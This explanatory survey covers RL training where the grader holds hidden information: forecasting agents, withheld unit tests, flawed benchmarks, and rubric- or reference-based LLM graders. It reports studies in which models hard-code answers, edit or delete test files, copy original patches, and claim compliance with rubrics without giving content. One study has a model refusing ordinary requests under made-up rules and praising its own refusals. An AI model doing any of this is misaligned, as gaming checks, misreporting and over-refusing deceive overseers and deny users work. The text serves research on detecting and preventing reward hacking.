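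More recent agents search for their own evidence during training. In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the shortfall of such an agent has two parts. Let $q$ be the best forecast from everything published by the cutoff, $q_H$ the best forecast from what the agent found, and $p$ its actual forecast. For a yes-or-no question with squared error,

$$\mathbb E\big[(q-p)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(q-q_H)^2\big]}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(q_H-p)^2\big]}_{\text{reporting gap}}$$

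Suppose the agent missed an article that would have justified a forecast of 90% in half of such cases and 50% in the other half. Without the article, the agent should forecast 70%. If it forecasts 80%, the information gap is 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.01. The agent can find the article by searching, so a reward for accurate forecasts can teach it to look for the article, much as such a reward can teach a policy to order a medical test.

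Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events and asked about most of them at several dates. On new questions with two or more possible outcomes, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability would score 0.771. They also gave each version of the model the evidence the other had found, which showed that both gaps had shrunk.

Better search has not been enough for models to match the accuracy of prediction markets. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to research Polymarket questions without seeing the market price. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other commercial models. But on these 265 questions, chosen because the market was undecided, all five models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, while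 the market scored 0.189. Training more clearly improved calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the model answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%. When the models could see the price, their forecasts all moved close to it and none reliably beat it, so a model trained with the price visible could earn most of its reward by copying it.

### How the scoring can go wrong

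A reward that favours honest probabilities can lose this property inside the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Ye and colleagues, extending a result by Bereket and Leskovec, prove that this changes which forecast training favours. In large groups, an outcome $k$ with probability $q(k)$ counts as if its probability were proportional to $q(k)/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards when $k$ happens. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. If the event happens, the squared errors are small and close together. If it does not, they are larger and further apart, by a factor of 0.7/0.3. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so training pushes the forecasts towards

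$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.7/0.3+0.3/0.7}\approx 0.84$$

The distortion grows as the forecasts rise, so the forecasts keep moving towards 100%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw this in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish. Adding penalties for such text reduced this problem.

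The choice of scoring rule also matters, because even rules that give the best expected score for reporting the true probability differ in how strongly they correct each error during training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five such rules. The logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, and the Brier rule gave 0.057. A rule that mainly counts errors near 50% gave 0.095, little better than the untrained model's 0.110. Most of the comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences mean little.

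A single outcome is also a noisy label. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games, and found that rewarding them on the actual result failed. They instead rewarded agreement with the share of past games won from similar positions. For a 70% chance, a single result has a variance of 0.21, while an average over 100 games has a variance of 0.0021. They also stopped the updates from altering the model's written reasoning, which the noise had been corrupting. A model with 7 billion parameters then matched the betting market's calibration. This method needs many similar past cases, which most political questions lack.

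### When the outcome leaks

Training on past events works only if the model cannot find out what happened. If a question or a search result reveals the outcome, the reward reinforces spotting the leaked answer, which is useless for a real forecast. Leaks in the test questions also make the model look better at forecasting than it is.

Chandak and colleagues had a language model write forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles, which contained the answers. Many questions gave the answer away, so a second model rewrote the revealing passages, and a final check discarded any question that still contained the answer. When the researchers skipped this cleaning, training on the questions made the forecasting model worse.

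Search engines are another source of leaks, even with a date limit. Publishers update articles after the printed date, and later events affect which pages rank highly. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched a fixed archive of news and used only articles from at least a month before the outcome was due.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. If researchers collect resolved questions in June, those asking whether something will happen by December will mostly be ones where it already has, so a model could score well on them by answering yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions originally due to close before they collected the data. They also trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because it began to memorize the outcomes on a second pass.

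Filters that block leaks can also block legitimate evidence. Afifi and colleagues excluded prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the cutoff and had another model, Claude Haiku, check every remaining result. In one example, the agent had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected the first two pages the agent tried to open, including a Wikipedia article on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Blocking such pages widens the information gap and may partly explain why the agent scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%.

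Waiting for the events to happen removes the problem. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents search the web each evening and answer questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The system stores each attempt, looks up the outcome a day later and only then updates the model. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. However, the method has to wait for each event to resolve, so a question about the next year would take a year to produce a reward.

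## Programs judged by tests the model never sees

A unit test checks a program by running a piece of its code on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. In reinforcement learning on code, a program typically has to pass all the tests to earn the reward. The tests cover only some of the inputs the program might receive, so a model that sees all the tests can write a program that handles only those inputs. Developers therefore often show the model a few tests and withhold the rest.

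Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The model sees three tests, which check that 2000 and 2024 are leap years and that 2023 is not. Five more tests are hidden from the model.

| Program | Three visible tests | 1900 (no) | 1996 (yes) | 2019 (no) | 2100 (no) | 2400 (yes) |
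|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns yes only for 2000 and 2024 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Returns yes for every year divisible by 4 | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Applies the full rule | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

All three programs would earn full reward if only the visible tests counted, but only the correct one does once the hidden tests are included. The other two each fail two of the five hidden tests, so their scores don't distinguish the program that memorised the examples from the one with an honest mistake. The program with the mistake would also have passed if the hidden tests had left out 1900 and 2100.

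Programs that rely on memorised answers rarely pass hidden tests. *X-Coder* (2026), a study of training on synthetic programming problems, reports a manual check of 700 answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty answers contained a shortcut, nearly always memorised sample answers. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm.

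### What withheld tests reveal

*SpecBench* (2026) counts a change to a program as reward hacking if it improves the score on public tests but not on private ones. As the leap-year example shows, an honest mistake can produce the same pattern. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked how often this happens. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, with ten minutes for each. The agent worked in a folder containing the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit any file. The researchers had removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

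Nine of the problems had faulty tests, for example tests that accepted only one of several valid outputs. The table's three percentage columns cover the other 145 problems. A heuristic is a program that passes many of the tests but doesn't work in general, such as one that returns 0 for every large input.

| Agent | Honest and correct | Hard-coded answers or altered tests | Heuristic | Hard-coded answers on faulty problems |
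|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

The models tested, all from 2025, rarely cheated on sound problems but often cheated on faulty ones, some of which were nearly impossible to pass without cheating. When Gabor and colleagues added models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a different setup, cheating declined across Anthropic's reasoning models but showed no clear trend overall. They caution that stronger models may have cheated less because they could solve more of the fixed set of problems without cheating.

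Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude's other heuristics passed both sets of tests, and some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing results on the two sets caught neither group.

A check for edited test files was less useful. It flagged only Gemini, which altered the test script once and deleted it several times after finishing. The programs Gemini submitted in these cases were all correct.

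Language models that read the programs detected cheating best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed no known case of cheating. On the nine faulty problems, it made four errors, mostly on debatable cases. However, people mainly reviewed submissions that a check had already flagged, and only 12 cases of cheating were found, so the judge may have missed more than these figures show. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite a study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

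### How a few bad examples spread

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to cheat. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and returns both. It earns the training reward if the returned test passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. A second check, the true reward, compares the answer with the original puzzle. The researchers kept this check out of training and used it to count how often a model earned the training reward without solving the puzzle.

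The researchers trained eight small open models with reinforcement learning alone, and two of them learned to tamper. They then tried the common recipe of fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by tampering.

Right after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B peaked at 80% to 90%, and their true reward fell. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5 7B tampered in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the same training, but its cheating rate stayed near zero, so a few bad examples do not always have this effect.

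The visible test could not have filtered out the bad examples, because they had all passed it. When Khalifa and colleagues instead used the true check to remove them before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B almost never cheated during reinforcement learning, and its true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried.

They also tested whether the habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and to harder LeetCode problems. The models saw up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated.

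| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after training | LeetCode, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | near zero | 17% | 10% |

In training, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had cheated by changing the test, but on HumanEval it hard-coded the visible answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The evidence for a very general disposition is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the HumanEval prompt used the same two-file format as the training task and also stated that only passing the test would earn a reward. A penalty for tampering during training reduced Qwen2.5 7B's cheating rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

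### Tests that require what the task leaves out

Hidden tests can also reject good programs. SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source software. The model receives a user's description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and the hidden tests come from the developer who fixed it. Benchmark builders usually check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's version. This shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix will earn it.

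OpenAI had experts screen SWE-bench in 2024 and published the 500 best problems as SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

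- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, accepting only particular details of the implementation.
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems show that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

One of the narrow cases concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a class had an argument marked as text, and the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". A model could meet this request in many ways, but the hidden test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, a helper function that the original developer wrote and the description never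 mentions. If a model's repair has no function with that name, the import fails, none of the checks in the file run, and the repair scores zero even if it draws the right diagram.

In another task, the developer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. In an example reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space, but the hidden test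 expected two.

Adding missing information to a task's description can make the task solvable. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests required something unstated. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported the folder name, Sample.app, but the hidden test expected Sample. No system had solved the task before the repair. After the researchers added a sentence about removing the .app ending, all five systems they tried solved it. To check each rewritten description, an engineer who had not seen the original solution wrote a program from the text alone. The researchers kept the description only if that program passed. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

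### Training on faulty tests

Unlike a flawed benchmark, which gives a misleading score, a flawed training set can change the model. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models looked for requirements that neither the description nor the existing code revealed, then wrote alternative repairs and ran the tests on them. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, the tests rejected a repair that at least one of the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed that the task had left 33 of them unspecified.

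The worst tasks, faulty ones that the model had never solved before training, did little harm. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the attempts don't change the model if they all fail. In a sample of 512 original tasks, these faulty tasks made up 11.1% of the total but supplied only 0.9% of the comparisons that could change the model. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the sample and supplied 19.5% of those comparisons.

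One task was to add a warning that a certain way of using a function would soon stop working. The description didn't give the wording, but the test required the original developer's sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two used the required sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore made the developer's sentence more likely and those four otherwise acceptable repairs less likely. In another task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the description specified but received no reward. The only attempt that received a reward had also changed a second function, which the description didn't mention.

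Like the doctor who distrusts positive tests, the model is tracking the label process, but here it has to predict a programmer's choices, which it can do from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a release of the software had added a parameter with that name.

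Training on many such tests plausibly strengthens a model's tendency to recall original patches or guess their authors' habits. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, and they did not establish whether the developer's sentence came from memory or a guess in the two successful attempts.

They measured the effect on coding ability by training Qwen3.5 9B on different sets of 512 tasks and testing it on software that was not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

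| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong repairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave better results on both benchmarks, but the differences were small and individual runs overlapped. The common shortcut of replacing tasks that the model never solved did not help on average, because it left the faulty tasks that were changing the model. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the model could eventually solve, so removing penalties for correct work may explain only part of the gain.

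*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies test results that flip at random, with new flips each time the model is given a problem. By contrast, a test that requires a particular sentence makes the same error every time, so repeating the task reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

### Tests that accept too much

The last row of the table concerns the opposite error. About a quarter of the different repairs that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong, usually because they broke something else. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong repairs did not detectably change the trained model.

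Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, got a clearer result with 4,889 tasks selected because a plausible but wrong repair could pass the original tests. They trained Qwen3.5 4B with the original tests and, separately, with stricter ones. With the stricter tests, the model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the original tests, it never exceeded 55.5% in the first 350. The model trained with stricter tests had mastered fewer of its training tasks by step 250, 29.0% compared with 40.9%, because wrong repairs no longer counted. Each result comes from a single run, but the stricter tests covered every task, whereas Zhang and colleagues had added tests to only 143 of 512.

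Even strict hidden tests accept the original patch, so finding it is a reliable way to pass. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a model solved 60.0% of its training tasks overall, 51.6% in attempts that fitted the code to visible tests, and 72.3% in attempts that retrieved parts of an existing solution. These are correlations, and the two kinds of attempt may have involved tasks of different difficulty. Dan and colleagues found more direct evidence. One model had copied the original solution word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks again.

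Developers can cut off network access and delete the code's later history. Dan and colleagues did both, but they acknowledge that this does not remove solutions the model memorised during its original training.

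## Graders given a reference answer or a rubric

Hidden tests can only check output that a computer can run, and answer keys suit only short answers. No simple program can decide whether a written proof is complete or whether advice to a patient is safe. For such tasks, developers have a language model score each response. This grader may be no better at the task than the model it grades, so developers often give it material that the trained model does not receive. For example, a grader given a worked solution to an Olympiad problem only has to compare the response with that solution, which is easier than solving the problem.

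The material can also be a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight $w_k$ for each. For a question about the acidity of water, one criterion might give ten points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and to 0 if it does not. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the share of the points earned:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

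### How much the material helps

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of the extra material. Their graders saw a question and two responses, and either chose the better response or declared a tie. The researchers ran each grader with and without the material and compared its choices with people's.

The hardest test used 148 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and human experts judged 136 pairs of solutions. When given the reference solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the experts (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation), which was 0.37 higher than without the reference. A program that checked only final answers reached 0.60, partly because it scored a pair as a tie whenever both answers were wrong.

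On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, the extra material more than doubled the graders' correlation with human ratings. The reference answer helped most, and adding a written description of the image to it helped little. On RewardBench, which tests whether graders prefer the same responses as people, rating guides raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. A model derived many of these guides from rated responses for each part of the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions.

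Giving the grader a solution also makes harder problems usable as tests, because even a cheap grader can then assess models stronger than itself. The solution can also provide hints for the models being tested. Zhou and colleagues selected mathematics problems that two Gemini models almost never solved, then had another model turn each solution into three hints. Accuracy rose from almost zero without hints to about 80% with all three. One or two hints were enough to distinguish models that had looked equally weak.

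*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested newer graders on 435 proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 7. The table shows how many points, on average, each grader's score was from the experts'.

| Grader | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
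| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a solution or marking scheme, all the graders gave scores that were too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. The marking scheme helped more than the solution, probably because it specifies how many points each step is worth. But the experts had used the same marking schemes, which explains some of the graders' agreement with them.

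A grader of this kind can also pick the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues' best grader chose one of sixteen proofs for each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for choosing by the experts' scores. But none of the proofs came from a model trained to get high scores from the grader.

### Claims in place of content

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models on science questions, using Qwen3-32B to grade answers against a rubric. In their baseline, a larger model that could see the rubric first wrote answers, and was told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The student learned to copy these answers without seeing the rubric, then was trained by reinforcement learning on the grader's scores.

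After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score was 0.830, but a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the responses for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. One task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution for particles that must keep a minimum distance apart. The response received full marks even though it described a derivation without giving it, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria."

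The researchers then had the same grader score the flagged responses again. They told it not to give credit for such claims alone and required it to quote the supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score for all responses fell to 0.404. Most of the drop came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations lowered the score by only about 0.02. The grader could therefore have recognised most of the empty claims, but the original prompt had no instruction to look for them.

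By that point, all eight responses received full credit on 41.2% of questions, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from on those questions.

In the first stage of Wang and colleagues' own method, the larger model again sees the rubric, but it guides text that the student writes, as in on-policy self-distillation. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the same grader. After 600 steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889. Since both methods used the same grader, its weakness alone does not explain the baseline's failure.

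Wang and colleagues suggest that the baseline student picked up claims of compliance from the answers it copied, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. They also ran the baseline without telling the larger model to maximise the score. In that run, the student learned to write outlines of what an answer should discuss or provide, without supplying the content. A search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

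### What the model can predict without the reference

The reference gives the grader the right answer, but the reward still depends on how the grader reads the response. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$. The grader rejects a right answer with probability $\beta$, accepts a wrong one with probability $\alpha$ and accepts an empty claim of success with probability $\varphi$. The empty claim earns more on average if

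$$\varphi>p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\,\alpha$$

With $\beta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.10$, an honest attempt at a problem the model solves 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.78. If the model solves the problem only 20% of the time, the expected reward falls to 0.27, so a claim that fools the grader 30% of the time earns more. To fool the grader, the model only needs wording that the grader tends to accept whatever the hidden solution is, so it doesn't have to predict the solution, which differs for every problem. Learning such wording is another case of tracking the label process.

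Training can reinforce such a trick only if the model tries it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which weakness a model would exploit first. Their graders compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference, and some accepted nearly empty responses. For each kind of nearly empty response, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it before reinforcement learning by how often the grader accepted it. They call the product exposure. In a batch of 256 responses, a trick that appears 2% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. One that appears 0.5% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 1.2, so the first should spread sooner.

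Models exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the trick that the grader accepted most often spread first in only six. Models exploited the grader only on problems that they had rarely solved before training. GRPO adds to the incentive on these problems, because the only rewarded response in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with 0.5 for each rewarded response when six of the eight are rewarded.

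The researchers had planted the tricks by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any, and the runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, since copying a teacher's claims of compliance would raise those claims' exposure in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues' coding models also learned to cheat after fine-tuning on data that included a small share of cheating examples.

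### A grader that reasons

A grader that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that reason with ones that score immediately. The standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. It scored the examples used to train smaller graders, and later evaluated the models trained with rewards from those graders. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

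| Grader used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Trained models' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | high |

The rubrics, which gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request, raised agreement but did not prevent reward hacking. Agreement on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of how well a grader would work in training, since the grader with the lowest agreement in the table produced the best scores.

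Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning grader, and found that it earned those high scores by refusing ordinary requests, citing rules it had made up, and then praising its own refusals. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the model's creative writing above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Changing the grading prompt to counter the tactic did not stop it from fooling gpt-oss-120b. A small grader trained to copy a larger one's reasoning may make the same mistakes, so a model trained to exploit the small grader can learn to exploit both.

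### Hiding the answer from part of the grader

A grader that sees the reference answer can mistakenly find it in a response that does not contain it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in training models to answer questions about images. When a program can check a criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and the program then compares the two. For criteria that require judgment, a language model sees a written reference but not the image, so it cannot work out the answer from the image and credit the response with it.

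The grader was tested on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The first column shows its accuracy on the ordinary responses, and the others show how often it wrongly gave credit to three kinds of faulty response. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy, ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
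| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Can also see the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Can also see the correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four versions look equally good on ordinary responses, but they differ on the kinds of response that training would reward by mistake. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' result, because the extracted value is still checked against the reference, although the reference cannot influence what the grader extracts from the response.

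The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with the full method and compared it with training on final answers alone. On three sets of training data, the full method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The two methods also differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much hiding the answer contributed.

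### What the rubric leaves out

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this problem from grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the results.

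Many of the criteria that the weak grader credited the model with newly meeting had not actually been met. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as giving credit when the response met only one part of a two-part criterion or only implied what the criterion required.

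Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the original model and the medical model trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

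About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational.

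They also found a warning sign that does not require a better grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same text without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores during training (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, the likelihood stopped rising partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

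Other researchers change the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model cannot fit one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Omitting criteria seems unlikely to stop a model from claiming in general terms that its answer complies, because a credulous grader could accept that claim whichever criteria remained.

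### Graders without a reference

Some tasks have no reference answer at all. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human expert. The weak grader was a copy of the model being trained, using the expert's grading instructions but no reference. Write $E$ for the score that the expert gives the trained model. The researchers measured how much of the possible gain each method recovered:

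$$\frac{E_{\text{method}}-E_{\text{before training}}}{E_{\text{trained on expert's scores}}-E_{\text{before training}}}$$

Training on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. Training on the weak grader's scores recovered 8% and 39% of these gains, or about 3 and 7 points. Those smaller gains were measured at the best checkpoint, after which the weak grader's scores kept rising while the expert's fell.

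Adding a rubric based on the expert's feedback raised the recovery to 35% for stories. The grader with the rubric recovered about the same share for experiment plans, no better than the plain weak grader. Each task had one rubric for all its prompts, so the rubric contained general grading advice rather than the answer to any one prompt.

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full written assessments worked much better. Repeating this during training, with assessments of the model's latest responses, recovered 80% to 100% of the gain for stories and all of it for experiment plans. For stories, the researchers also trained a grader on the same amount of data but with only the expert's numerical scores. The model learned to exploit this grader within 200 steps of each update. Written comments without scores worked as well as comments with scores, given the same amount of data.

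A score does not show whether the expert disliked a story's plot or its clichés, so a grader trained on scores alone may learn to reward features that only correlate with quality. The written assessment gives reasons, which still apply when the stories change. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Full recovery also means only that the expert model rated the result as highly as the result of training directly on its scores. If the expert model has blind spots like those of gpt-oss-120b, a model trained either way can learn to exploit them.

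### Graders with a written code of conduct

The hidden material can also be rules for how the model should behave. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns a written safety specification through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the grader reads the relevant rules, but the model does not have them in its prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the aim as teaching the model to identify which rules apply to a request and reason about them. This avoids putting a long document in every prompt, where the model might overlook the relevant part.

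Unlike a reference solution, which applies to one problem, the same rules apply to many requests, so the model can largely learn them during training without seeing them. However, it can learn only the parts of a rule that the training requests test. Suppose a rule forbids giving out private addresses, and every training request asks for the address of a living person. A model that protects everyone's address and one that protects only living people's addresses earn the same reward. They differ only when somebody asks about a person who has died.

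Evidence on how the method generalises is mixed. OpenAI's original paper reported better generalisation outside the training data, and Liu and colleagues cite the method as a successful use of reasoning models as graders. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) objects that memorising a fixed specification is inflexible, because rules differ between applications and change over time. It proposes giving the model short rules to reason about when it is in use, so the rules are no longer hidden from it.

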